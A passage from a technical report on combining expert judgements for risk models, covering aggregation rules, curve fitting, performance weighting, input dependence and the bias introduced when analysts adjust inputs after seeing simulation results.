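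The log-odds average makes sense if panellists are about as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. It is as sensitive to very low answers as the mean is to high ones. Ash's change from 3% to 0.03% cuts it by more than half, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero unless the analyst replaces that answer with a small positive number.

The gap between the rules tends to be widest for rare events, because panellists have little data on them and often disagree by factors of ten or a hundred. Small probabilities alone don't widen the gap. If every citrus answer were a thousand times smaller, the mean would still be 1.3 times the median. When answers differ as much as they did for the earthquakes, the mean is roughly the highest answer divided by the number of panellists. An analyst who then uses the median or the log-odds average is betting that the most worried panellist is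 wrong. If the decision depends on expected harm and nobody has refuted that panellist, the mean is easier to defend.

For ordinary events, the choice of rule has made little difference to accuracy. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 rules on 25 questions about whether published findings would replicate, and some of the same rules on two sets of forecasts from the intelligence tournament. Average Brier scores ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15 on the replication questions, from 0.09 to 0.10 on one set of forecasts, and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the other. The mean and the median usually ranked near the bottom, but the researchers didn't consider any of the differences significant.

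The rule that did best took the mean and pushed it towards 0 or 1. This works when the mean is usually on the correct side of 50%, as it was for more than 84% of these questions. However, the researchers tuned how strongly to push the mean on questions whose answers they knew. The setting they used for the replication questions would turn a mean probability of 10.4% into about 0.01%, so it is unsuitable for a risk model.

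### Turning a few points into a curve

A Monte Carlo simulation needs a whole distribution for each uncertain quantity, but the panellists have given only three or four numbers. The analyst usually fits a standard curve to those numbers. A beta distribution runs from 0 to 1 and can skew in either direction, so it suits proportions. A lognormal distribution starts at zero and has no upper limit, with a long tail of high values, so it suits quantities such as costs or numbers of insects.

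Suppose that Elm's final answer is a best guess of 10% with an 80% range of 3.3% to 30%. The analyst treats the best guess as the median and assumes that Elm's remaining 20% splits equally between the two ends. The upper limit is three times the median and the lower limit is a third of it, so the limits are equally far from the median on a logarithmic scale, as a lognormal requires. In a bell curve, the middle 80% lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore

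ln(30 / 10) / 1.28 = 0.86

This number and the median define the entire curve. A beta with parameters of about 1.5 and 8.6 also matches Elm's range, with 10% of its probability below 3.3% and 10% above 30%, but its median is nearly 13%. The lognormal gives a 3% chance that more than half of all shipments carry the pest, whereas the beta gives 0.7%. The lognormal even gives a 0.4% chance that the share exceeds 100%.

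Fitting a curve can also move the average. Elm's best guess was 10%, but the fitted lognormal has a mean of 14.4% and the fitted beta about 15%, because both have long upper tails. The expected number of missed shipments depends on these means, so an agency that switches from best guesses to curves may get a higher estimate even if no panellist changes an answer.

A beta on a fixed scale and a lognormal each have two adjustable parameters, so they can match two points exactly but usually not three. The software then looks for the curve whose probabilities come closest to the stated ones, typically by minimising the sum of squared differences. Oakley (2021), in *Getting Started with SHELF*, demonstrates this with a candidate's share of the vote. Two imaginary experts agree on a 25% chance that the share is below 25, an even chance that it is below 30, and a 75% chance that it is below 40.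 The fitted curves nearly agree at those points but not in the upper tail:

| Curve | Chance of a share below 40 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 77.0% | 51.2 |
| Lognormal | 76.7% | 55.3 |
| Log Student-t | 76.8% | 64.1 |

The log Student-t, which is similar to the lognormal but has heavier tails, fits the three points best, but Oakley suggests that an analyst might prefer the beta distribution because a vote share can't exceed 100%.

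Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that any such curve adds information the expert never gave and may not agree with. They describe a simpler method that spreads the probability evenly between each pair of adjacent stated points, which produces a staircase shape. The analyst still has to decide where the distribution ends, commonly 10% of the full range beyond the lowest and highest answers.

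The choice of curve hardly matters if the output depends on the middle of the distribution. If the output depends on the tail, a measure of fit at three central points won't identify the right curve. It is better to ask the panel about the tail directly, for example "What is the chance that more than half the shipments carry the pest?", and to show panellists the fitted curve so they can object to it.

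### Averaging curves or averaging quantiles

The usual way to combine the panellists' distributions is the linear pool, which averages their probabilities. If five panellists put the chance that the share is below 10% at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the pooled probability is 0.58. In a simulation, the computer picks a panellist at random on each pass and then draws a value from that person's distribution.

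The alternative is to average the quantiles, meaning the 10th percentiles, the medians, the 90th percentiles and so on. This needs only a spreadsheet and no fitted curves, but the answer can be very different. Suppose that Ash and Oak give these final distributions, and that the probability is spread evenly between their stated points:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
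| Ash | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Oak | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Average of the quantiles | 8% | 14% | 22.5% |

The middle 80% of the quantile average runs from 8% to 22.5%, compared with 1.5% to about 36% for the linear pool. The quantile average also puts over 40% of its probability between 5% and 15%, a range to which Ash and Oak each gave at most 10%. The two panellists disagree about whether the share is low or high, but under the quantile average it is probably in between.

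Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows why this happens. For the linear pool,

variance = average of the panellists' variances + variance of their means

The second term is the disagreement between panellists. The variance of the quantile average is at most the average of the panellists' variances, and it does not depend on how far apart their estimates are. If Oak added 30 points to all three figures, the quantile average would move up by 15 points and its width would stay the same.

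Cooke also tested the two methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions with known answers from their own fields. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the quantile average as inaccurate in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in two. But the 49 studies had a median of only about ten of these questions each, and a test on so few questions detects overconfidence much more readily than excessive caution, so a distribution wide enough to always contain the truth will usually pass.

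The main complaint against the linear pool is that it is too cautious. The standard goal, as stated in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), is to make forecasts as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated, and a pool of overlapping, well-calibrated distributions can be wider than necessary. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler therefore defend averaging quantiles. They show that both methods give the same mean but that the quantile average is always narrower, and they support their case with professional forecasts of American growth and inflation.

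Economic forecasters work from much the same published data, so their distributions probably overlap far more than Ash's and Oak's do. When distributions overlap, the two methods give similar results, and the quantile average's slightly greater sharpness may help. When they don't, the quantile average hides the experts' disagreement, which is the panel's most important finding. The linear pool is therefore the safer default for a small panel working on a poorly understood risk. Averaging quantiles is better suited to interpolation, as when experts have described how widely a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres and the analyst needs a distribution for 15.

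Distributions are useful even if the model takes only a single number. In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of the pooled distribution was close to the true figure of 200. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that, across 570 such predictions, averaging the medians typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the pooled distribution.

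### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights treat a careful panellist and a wildly overconfident one alike. Roger Cooke's classical model, which takes its name from classical hypothesis testing, instead weights people by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the panellists don't. For each seed question and each question of interest, the panellists give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The analyst then does the following:

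1. Count how often the truth falls below a panellist's 5th percentile, between the 5th percentile and the median, between the median and the 95th percentile, and above the 95th percentile. In the long run, the shares should be 5, 45, 45 and 5%.
2. Calculate the probability that a perfectly calibrated panellist would miss these shares by at least as much. This is the calibration score, and a score near zero means poor calibration.
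3. Calculate an information score, which is higher the more concentrated the panellist's distributions are.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the panellist's weight, and set it to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

The calibration score varies far more than the information score, so it largely determines the weights. With ten seed questions, it is also very noisy. The best possible score is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Moving one true value from just above the median to below the 5th percentile changes the counts to 2, 4, 3 and 1 and lowers the score to 0.31. A panellist whose 90% ranges miss four times in ten, twice on each side, scores 0.10 and still passes the usual cut-off of 0.05.

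In an odder example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical 90% ranges for ten questions and differ only in that one gets four medians exactly right. That expert scores lower, 0.39 against 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling below the median. Hanea and Nane conclude that differences between reasonably good scores mean little, and they now recommend at least 15 seed questions, up from the traditional eight to ten.

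Even so, performance weighting has a good record. Cooke and colleagues repeatedly calculated weights from about 80% of a study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. Nearly all the gain came from narrower distributions, since the performance-weighted combinations were slightly less well calibrated (0.43 on average, against 0.54 for equal weights). They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, and found that real experts differed from each other more than chance would explain. Cooke designed both the weights and the scoring rule, so these comparisons test the method by its own standard, but the shuffling result does show that some experts express uncertainty better than others.

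Individual experts' weights are much less stable than the overall record. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible training sets. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions the analyst left out. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reports that a single expert received all the weight in 15 of 45 panels.

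One of those panels, made up of three property managers and two risk analysts, forecast office rents. On 16 seed questions, the weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.33, compared with 0.06 for equal weights, so weighting seems to have helped a great deal, although it gave one manager all the weight. Removing a single seed question changed the combined distribution substantially in eight of the 16 cases, by about as much as the experts differed among themselves.

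The number of panellists matters less here than how many seed questions each answers. Cooke recommends at least four experts, preferably six, and ten seed questions. Twelve of the 49 later studies had only four or five experts, and performance weights outscored equal weights in 11 of them, although this comparison used the same questions to set and judge the weights. A panel of five can therefore use the model if its members will answer 15 good seed questions from their own field. At ten minutes each, these would add two and a half hours to the mini-Delphi described earlier. Hanea and colleagues note that weighting people by their probabilities for events takes many more questions than weighting them by their estimates of quantities, so the method is impractical for an input such as the chance that the pest arrives.

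Most small panels should use equal weights for the main result and, if they have seed questions, report the performance-weighted result next to it. If the two differ greatly, the result depends on which experts the agency trusts. The practice questions can still reveal an expert whose ranges miss nearly every time, and that expert needs more training before the real questions begin.

### Agreeing on one distribution

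In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the panel agrees on a single distribution instead of combining individual ones with a formula. Panellists first give private distributions and discuss them, as in IDEA, but they don't then estimate again alone. Instead, a facilitator helps them agree on a distribution that describes what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing all the evidence and arguments, which need not match any panellist's own belief.

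In Oakley's voting example, Expert A gives a lower quartile, median and upper quartile of 25, 30 and 35, and Expert B gives 30, 35 and 50. They agree on 25, 30 and 40, whereas averaging the quantiles would have given 27.5, 32.5 and 42.5. The agreed distribution keeps A's median but moves A's upper quartile towards B's. This could result if B accepted that A had better evidence but persuaded A that a surprise was possible, which is the kind of argument no averaging rule can take into account.

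A distribution agreed through SHELF can't be recalculated from the private answers, and another facilitator might have led the same people to a different one. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, point out that agreeing on several quantities typically takes days and carries the usual risks of live discussion. A panel that uses SHELF should also publish its members' private distributions. If the agreed range is much narrower than the linear pool of those distributions, the panel should record its argument for ruling out the excluded values.

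### Bayesian reconciliation

Panellists who have read each other's reasons are not independent, so weighting their answers equally can count the same argument several times. To address this, Wilson and colleagues treat the final Delphi answers as data. They start with a decision maker's prior distribution, which describes what that person believed before hearing the panel. They then group panellists who gave similar reasons and model answers as more alike within a group than between groups. Updating the prior on the answers gives the combined distribution, which represents what the decision maker should now believe.

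In one example, ten experts estimate the chance that a pump fails in a flash flood. Eight of them reason alike and give probabilities from 0.33 to 0.49, averaging 0.41. The other two reason differently and give 0.09 and 0.11. Weighting all ten equally gives 0.35. The reconciled figure is 0.30, because the eight similar answers count for less than eight independent ones would.

On the 45 panels in the Delft database, the method did clearly better than equal weights, with a probability of 0.999 that its average score is higher. It was barely distinguishable from Cooke's model, with a probability of 0.66 that its average score is higher, but it needs no seed questions to produce a result. The researchers did not group the experts in this test, so the test doesn't show whether grouping helps. None of the panels used probabilistic Delphi, and nobody had yet applied the method to a new elicitation.

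When the panel is small, the analyst's choices strongly affect the reconciled result. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the decision maker's prior has more influence when there are few experts. The way experts are grouped also affects the result. Oak is the only citrus panellist whose estimate rests on the outbreak. Putting Oak in one group and the other four in another, then averaging the two group means, would raise the answer from 10.4% to 15.9%. The full model's answer would also rise, but by less. Someone who has not seen the estimates should therefore form the groups from the written reasons alone, and the analyst should report the result under at least two priors.

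### Inputs that depend on each other

The agency now has a distribution for each input, and most simulation software will draw from them independently by default. Cooke and Goossens say that assuming independence is usually wrong and sometimes seriously wrong. The inputs can be linked because the same unknown fact affects several of them, or because a panellist who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others.

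The pest model from the beginning of the report multiplies three uncertain probabilities, centred on 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The table shows what happens if they always rise and fall together, an extreme case that gives an upper limit on the effect:

| | Mean | Median | Middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 6% | a little over 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Inputs that move together | 7.6% | 6% | 1.1% to 17% |

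The spread grows, as expected when high values occur together. The mean also rises because, for any two quantities,

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance

Positive dependence between inputs raises the average output of a model that multiplies them, and negative dependence lowers it. In a model that adds its inputs, dependence changes only the spread of the output.

Asking conditional questions helps only if panellists think them through. Suppose that half of all arriving pests are hardy. A hardy pest has a 0.6 chance of getting past inspection and then a 0.45 chance of establishing itself. For a delicate pest, the chances are 0.2 and 0.15. The averages over all pests are 0.4 and 0.3, as in the model. But three-quarters of the pests that get past inspection are hardy, so the correct answer to "If it gets past inspection, what is the chance that it establishes itself?" is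 0.375, and the output should be 7.5%, not 6%. Panellists can easily miss this, so it is safer to ask about hardy and delicate pests separately and combine the answers in the model.

Multiplying the mean probabilities for each step can misstate the probability of the whole chain, just as multiplying medians can. Suppose an optimist gives 0.2 for all three steps and a pessimist gives 0.8. The mean for each step is 0.5, and the product of the means is 0.125. But the optimist's product is 0.008 and the pessimist's is 0.512, which average 0.26, more than twice as much. The product of the means is lower because it includes combinations that neither person believes, such as one person's view of inspection with the other's view of the climate.

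To fix this, the analyst can pick one panellist at random on each pass of the simulation and draw every input from that person's distributions. This keeps each panellist's answers together and requires nothing extra, provided that everyone answered every question. It doesn't capture links between inputs that arise from one person's uncertainty, such as Elm's doubt about whether the pest is hardy. To check whether those links matter, the analyst can run the model once with independent inputs and once with inputs that move together. The panel needs to estimate how strongly the inputs are linked only if the two runs lead to different decisions.

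## What happens when analysts change parameters after seeing the plotted results

Once every input has a distribution, the analyst runs the simulation and plots the output. Sometimes the plot looks wrong, for example because the curve extends to values that nobody on the team takes seriously, or because its centre is twice what they expected. The analyst can change an input and rerun the model in about a minute, and in a small project can do so without anyone else knowing.

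Panellists also change numbers after seeing a plot, at an earlier stage. In any careful elicitation, a panellist looks at the curve the analyst has fitted to their answers and asks for a different one if it doesn't match what they think. This makes the input a better record of the panel's judgement, because the panellist is comparing the curve with a belief about that same quantity, which they held before seeing the plot. An analyst who changes an input to get a more believable output is instead comparing the output with an expectation about the answer the team built the model to find, so the conclusion starts to influence the evidence for it.

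### Correcting a curve that misstates a belief

Elm's answers didn't cover the possibility that more than half of all citrus shipments carry the pest. Of the two curves fitted earlier to those answers, the lognormal made this about four times as likely as the beta did. If Elm sees the lognormal and says that more than half is barely conceivable, the analyst should switch to the beta. Elm's opinion hasn't changed, but the analyst had guessed what Elm thought about such high shares, and only Elm knows whether the guess was right.

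*On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (Gosling, 2008) shows how much room an expert's estimates leave for wrong guesses about the shape of a distribution. If an expert puts the median at 0 and the quartiles at −0.67 and 0.67, a normal curve fits all three values, but so do a Student-t curve with five degrees of freedom and a Cauchy curve, which have heavier tails. The chance of a value above 4 is about 1 in 30,000 on the normal curve, 1 in 260 on the Student-t and 1 in 19 on the Cauchy.

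Also asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles has limited benefit, because people can't state probabilities very precisely. Gosling allows for errors of 2.5 percentage points in each probability and 0.05 in each value, and finds that almost any symmetric curve with a single peak still fits all five answers. Analysts can respond by showing experts what the fitted curve implies and asking whether they want to revise their answers, though Gosling warns that even this can't make their judgements exact.

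The software for SHELF, the framework in which a panel agrees on one distribution, has a function that reports values from the fitted curve for experts to check. Oakley explains in *Report quantiles and probabilities from the fitted probability distributions* that the function by default reports the curve at the same points the expert gave. The software has already fitted the curve to those points, so an expert who checks only them will usually approve. The analyst can also request other values that an expert is more likely to object to, such as the probability of a value below 60 or the two values that divide the distribution into three equally likely ranges.

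All of this depends on the panellist not knowing how the curve will affect the output. Suppose Elm runs the inspection service and has already seen the model predict an embarrassing number of missed shipments. If Elm now asks for a thinner upper tail, nobody else can tell whether the reason is that the curve misstated Elm's belief or that the result was unwelcome, and Elm may not know either.

### What happened when experts checked their curves

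Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, built a procedure around such checks. The expert first places chips on a grid to show which values are likely. The software fits a curve to the chips, and the expert accepts it or moves the chips. The software keeps only the mean of this curve. The expert then gives a reasonable lower and upper bound for the mean, looks at a second fitted curve, and accepts it or changes the bounds. In the fifth step, the analyst uses the accepted curve.

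The second check is more important than it looks, because the fitting method determines how much probability lies between the expert's "reasonable" bounds. The software lists the expert's estimate 100 times and each bound ten times, then fits a skewed normal curve to these 120 numbers. If the bounds are equally far from the estimate, they lie about 2.4 standard deviations from it, so the curve has more than 98% of its probability between them. An expert who meant a range with a 90% chance of being right gets a curve that is about a third too narrow, and can discover this only by looking at it. Veen and colleagues concede that this step may be too simple, and they use the graph to correct it.

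They tried the method in three small studies. In the first, nine university-trained adults used versions of the first two steps, and all nine said the final curve represented their beliefs accurately. Yet three of the nine also said they hadn't understood what the chips meant in at least one version. Those three said they understood the finished curve, but people may approve a plausible curve without having much of a belief to compare it with.

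In the second study, four employees of a staffing company predicted five sales figures, and their curves came close to the company's own budgets. This shows that the method can reproduce the company's expectations, but not that those expectations were right. In the third study, the predictions could be compared with the actual result. Four regional directors of a financial institution predicted the average turnover per professional in the first quarter of 2016. On a scale that the researchers altered to protect business secrets, the actual figure was about 2.29, and the directors' estimates were 1.97, 2.15, 2.16 and 2.35. The lowest estimate was nearly three of that director's own standard deviations below the actual figure. All four directors had accepted their curves, so acceptance shows that a curve matches a belief, but not that the belief is accurate. The studies also had no comparison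 group without the checks, so they can't show how much the checks improved the curves.

In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) showed experts what several of their answers implied together. Three hospital consultants who were helping to plan a clinical trial of a new test for motor neurone disease estimated five probabilities. These included the chance that the existing test is positive when a patient enters the trial, and the chance that it turns positive six months later if it was first negative. In an online application, each consultant gave limits, quartiles and a median for every probability, and accepted or changed the best-fitting curve.

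The application then made two checks. First, it combined the answers to estimate the share of all patients who would test negative and then test positive six months later. Second, it used the medians to draw 100 imaginary patients, coloured by their results on both tests. If a consultant disagreed with what either check showed, the application listed the answers that would need to change.

Suppose a consultant estimates that a patient has a 60% chance of testing positive immediately and, if not, a 70% chance of testing positive later. Of 100 patients, 40 would test negative at first, and 28 of those would test positive later. If the consultant remembers only about ten such patients in every hundred, the estimates don't match that experience. Either raising the first estimate to 86% or lowering the second to 25% would fix the mismatch.

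This check falls between correcting a fitted curve and adjusting an input to suit the result. A consultant may know from the clinic how many patients test positive late, so the count can help them judge the answers that produced it. But the 100 patients also show how well the new test performs, which is what the trial is meant to measure, and two of the three consultants had helped to write its grant application. Someone who wanted the new test to look promising could use the same screen to change their answers until it did. Williams and colleagues don't report how many answers changed after the checks, so their study shows that such checks are practical but not how they affect the estimates.

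### What a thinner tail does to the mean

An adjustment after results can look minor and still change the conclusion. Suppose that a panel estimates how often some damaging event happens. It gives the yearly rate a median of 2% and a 95th percentile of 20%, and the analyst fits a lognormal. The standard deviation of the logarithm follows as it did for Elm's curve, with 1.645 for the 95th percentile in place of 1.28:

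σ = ln(20 / 2) / 1.645 = 1.40

The mean of a lognormal is its median multiplied by e raised to the power σ²/2:

2% × e^0.98 = 5.3%

The analyst plots the result, finds a rate of 20% hard to believe, and cuts the 95th percentile to 10%. The median stays where it was, but nearly everything else moves:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 2% |
| 95th percentile | 20% | 10% |
| 5th percentile | 0.2% | 0.4% |
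| Mean | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Chance that the rate is above 20% | 5% | 0.9% |

If the event costs $10 million each time, the expected loss falls from about $530,000 a year to about $320,000, so a preventive measure that costs $400,000 a year is no longer worth buying. The lower end of the curve has moved too, because a lognormal is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Rates as low as 0.2% are now less likely, although the analyst had not objected to them.

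The result is this sensitive because the top 5% of the original curve contributes 40% of the mean. A panel usually has the least evidence about that part of the curve, which also tends to look strange on a plot. On a linear axis, the original curve has a sharp peak near 0.3% and a tail that seems endless. On a logarithmic axis, it is a bell curve centred on 2%, and an analyst who had plotted it that way might never have thought of changing it.

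The analyst could instead have asked the panel whether it really meant a one-in-twenty chance that the rate exceeds 20% a year. If the panellists had said no before seeing the expected loss, the same cut from 20% to 10% would have corrected the fitted curve.

### Which input to change

The pest model multiplies three probabilities, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, to get 6%. Suppose that the analyst thinks 3% would be more realistic. There are many ways to get there:

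| Change | Arrives | Gets past inspection | Establishes itself | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the first input | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Halve the second | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Halve the third | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 3% |
| Cut each by a fifth | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.24 | about 3% |

Even if 3% is correct, the output gives no reason to prefer one row to another. The analyst has to choose on other grounds, and may well pick the input with the least documentation or the one whose defender is no longer present.

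The choice matters when the agency uses the model for anything beyond the headline figure. Suppose it is considering a second inspection that would lower the chance of a pest getting past inspection by 0.1. If the analyst halved the chance of arrival, the second inspection cuts the risk by a quarter, from 3% to 2.25%. If the analyst instead halved the chance of getting past inspection, it cuts the risk by half, from 3% to 1.5%. The two versions of the model give the same initial risk but can lead to different decisions about the second inspection, and the plot that prompted the revision contained no information about inspections.

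### Pulling back only the results that look too high

Analysts seldom scrutinize surprisingly high and surprisingly low results equally. A team worried about seeming alarmist will question a high risk estimate and accept a low one, while a team seeking funding may do the opposite.

To see what this does, suppose that a model's outputs scatter around the truth in a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. Also suppose, generously, that the analyst knows the true value. Whenever an output is too high, the analyst pulls it back to the truth, and whenever it is too low, the analyst leaves it alone. Half of the outputs are now exactly right. The other half are too low, by 0.8s on average. The average of all the outputs has therefore fallen by

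½ × 0.8s = 0.4s

If the analyst's idea of the truth is half a standard deviation too low, correcting the results lowers the average by 0.7s, when it would have been right without any correction.

The corrections don't make any single output worse. In the first case, where the analyst knows the truth, they halve the average squared error, which helps with a one-off decision but does harm when somebody combines many outputs. If an agency averages 25 independent, unadjusted estimates, the errors mostly cancel and the average is typically off by only 0.2s. If it averages 25 estimates after the one-sided correction, the result is off by about 0.4s, and adding more estimates won't improve it. An agency that sets its budget by adding up the risks from 25 pests would do better to leave every estimate unadjusted.

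Analysts can bias their results by looking for errors in only one direction, even if every correction they make is right. Suppose spreadsheet errors are as likely to halve an output as to double it, and the team looks for errors only when a risk seems too high. The team finds and corrects the doublings but leaves the halvings, so the remaining errors all make risks look smaller than they are.

### Counting one intuition twice

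Suppose that the agency's director thinks, from long experience, that the pest has about a 1.5% chance of establishing itself, while the panel's model gives 6%. If the director trusts the two equally, it is reasonable to settle halfway between them. For small probabilities, halfway is best measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives

√(1.5 × 6) = 3%

Now suppose that the analyst shares the director's intuition and has already adjusted the inputs until the model gives 3%. The director doesn't know this, takes the 3% for the panel's independent view, and splits the difference again:

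√(1.5 × 3) = 2.1%

The intuition now has three-quarters of the weight and the panel one-quarter, although the director meant to weight them equally.

If the analyst keeps adjusting the inputs until the output is 1.5%, the director will conclude that the model has confirmed a lifetime's experience. The agreement is worthless as evidence, because the analyst would have kept adjusting until it appeared. It will also make the director too confident. When two independent and equally uncertain estimates agree, their average is about 30% less uncertain than either one. The director would assume the same reduction here, even though the adjusted model added no information.

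Readers of the finished report would find this hard to detect. The report might give the inputs as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, each within the range the panel considered plausible. The panel's uncertainty makes the adjustment easy to defend, because a wide range gives the analyst many plausible values to choose from. Readers could detect the double counting only if the report also included the panel's original figures.

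### When a surprising output is a good reason to change something

Analysts still have good reason to look at the output. *Identification of Logical Errors through Monte-Carlo Simulation* (2010) recommends analysing the many scenarios that a simulation produces for insight into how a spreadsheet model works, and an absurd scenario is often the quickest way to find a mistake. If someone enters the citrus panel's estimate as 8 instead of 8%, the model computes 400 × 8 × 0.4 and gives 1,280 missed shipments out of 400. Analysts can recognise and correct this error without relying on anyone's expectations or opinions about pests.

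The motor neurone trial is a less obvious example. Besides the five probabilities, Williams and colleagues asked the consultants ten questions with known answers, to compare SHELF with Cooke's performance weights and with equal weights. SHELF's agreed distributions did best on two scoring rules and Cooke's combination did best on the third, though three experts and ten questions give little basis for choosing between methods. One consultant had a squared-error score of 2,940, while the other two scored about 25 each. That consultant's answers stood out only on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people rather than percentages.

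Williams and colleagues suspect that the change of scale was the cause. Discussion brought the group's answers closer together, but Cooke's model used the original answers and gave this consultant zero weight. Without the four questions, the consultant's weight would have been 45%, the largest of the three. An analyst who saw that score and asked about the units would have been right to do so, and might have kept one of the panel's three experts from being excluded.

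A strange output can also reveal that a person's beliefs are inconsistent. Anyone who accepts the pest model's three inputs and its structure has to accept 6% as well. If they can't, they must give up an input, the structure or their disbelief, and working out which is progress. A panellist might realise that they had forgotten how hardy the pests that get past inspection tend to be. In the earlier example, correcting this raised the output, so an analyst who had cut an input because 6% looked high would have moved the output in the wrong direction.

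The best argument for revising inputs is that knowledge about the output is also evidence, and probability theory allows it to change estimates of the inputs. Suppose an analyst finds records that the panel hadn't seen, covering 100 comparable pests, three of which established themselves within ten years. If the agency trusts the records and the model equally, the combined estimate is the geometric mean of the records' 3% and the model's 6%, which is √(3 × 6), or 4.2%.

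The inputs then have to change to match, and there is a principled way to do it. On a logarithmic scale, each input takes a share of the correction in proportion to its variance. Suppose that the panel is twice as unsure about inspection as about arrival, and three times as unsure about establishment. The variances are then in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9, so the third input absorbs nine-fourteenths of the change:

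| | Arrives | Gets past inspection | Establishes itself | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's estimates | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6% |
| After using the records | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 4.2% |

All three inputs change, and the least certain one changes most, but none changes as much as the input the analyst halved to reach a preferred answer. The calculation assumes that the panel's errors on the three steps are independent and that the model's structure is correct. It also needs a source for the 3% and a statement of how reliable that figure is.

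An intuition can enter the calculation in the same way if somebody writes it down with a range. Many intuitions would carry little weight once written down. An analyst who thinks a result looks high may be relying on the same reports that the panel has already read, and including that intuition would then count those reports twice.

### What published models reveal

A series of models by David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and two colleagues shows how hard it is to tell from a paper whether the output influenced the inputs. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022) compares two ways of protecting humanity's long-term future. One is preparing foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, to feed people if a nuclear war darkens the sky. The other is research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do every human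 task at least as well as people. One version of the model uses Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of researchers, and the other uses Sandberg's inputs. Only eight of the 32 researchers invited answered the survey, and two of those eight co-wrote the paper.

The paper doesn't report anyone changing an input because a plot looked wrong, but one step comes fairly close. For the yearly probability of nuclear war in the survey version, the researchers started from a published risk analysis with a mean of about 2%. They lowered this to about 0.8% because there had been no such war in the 47 years since 1975. To "further enforce sensible estimates", they then cut off the highest remaining values at a limit that also depends on the number of years without a war.

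That cut-off removes only high values, and it uses the same peaceful years a second time. However, it isn't evidence that the researchers adjusted the inputs to get the answer they wanted. They work on resilient foods, which look less valuable when the probability of war is lower. They also published the rule, so readers can disagree with it, which they couldn't do if someone had lowered the number without saying so.

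Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues record a vaguer change in a companion paper, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021). They used an existing model of AGI safety research by others, but raised the cost of a researcher, dropped one calculation method, counted the effect of additional researchers instead of the average effect, and made what they call "better behaved distributions". These changes roughly doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of AGI safety and considerably widened its uncertainty.

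The paper attributes the wider uncertainty to the dropped method, but doesn't explain what was wrong with the old distributions. A reader can't tell whether the researchers changed them because they allowed impossible values, which would be a repair, or because the results looked odd, which would be an adjustment after seeing the results. Again, the change favoured the cause that competed with the researchers' own.

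Changes to a model's structure raise the same question. *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2018) describes adding routes by which a catastrophe could damage the far future. According to the 2022 paper, an earlier version had counted only the collapse of civilisation without recovery, before the researchers realised there were other routes. They were right to add them if the omission was real. But every harmful route added makes the catastrophe look worse and preparation more valuable, so modellers who look for missing routes also need to look just as hard for reasons why preparation might fail or backfire. The 2022 paper includes one such reason, that a backup food supply might make governments less careful about nuclear weapons.

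In these models, an analyst who trimmed a tail could greatly change the average cost-effectiveness ratio without much affecting the probability that one investment is better than the other. For the next dollar spent, resilient foods were on average 400 times as cost-effective as AGI safety in the survey version and 100 times in Sandberg's version. The survey version had much wider distributions, and Denkenberger and colleagues explain that its mean is partly due to a small chance of very high cost-effectiveness. The probability that resilient foods are the better investment was nearly the same in both versions, at 98% and 99%.

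Denkenberger and colleagues say that readers should judge such a model's outputs by how defensible its structure and distributions are. That is the right approach, and the opposite of judging the inputs by how reasonable the output looks. They also deliberately changed inputs after seeing the results, to find out what would reverse them. It took three pessimistic inputs at once in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's, to make AGI safety the more cost-effective choice at the margin. This kind of change is harmless because the original estimates stay in place and readers see both sets.

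Livermore's follow-up earthquake study may be a closer example of experts adjusting their answers after seeing results, but the laboratory also changed other parts of the study, so nobody can tell how the experts' revisions affected its accuracy.

### The nearest thing to a measurement

None of these studies measures what happens to a model's accuracy when analysts change its inputs after seeing the output. The closest parallel is sales forecasting in businesses. Many companies use a computer to forecast sales of each product, and a planner then reviews the forecast and changes it if it seems wrong. The actual sales figures arrive a few weeks later, so researchers can check whether the change helped.

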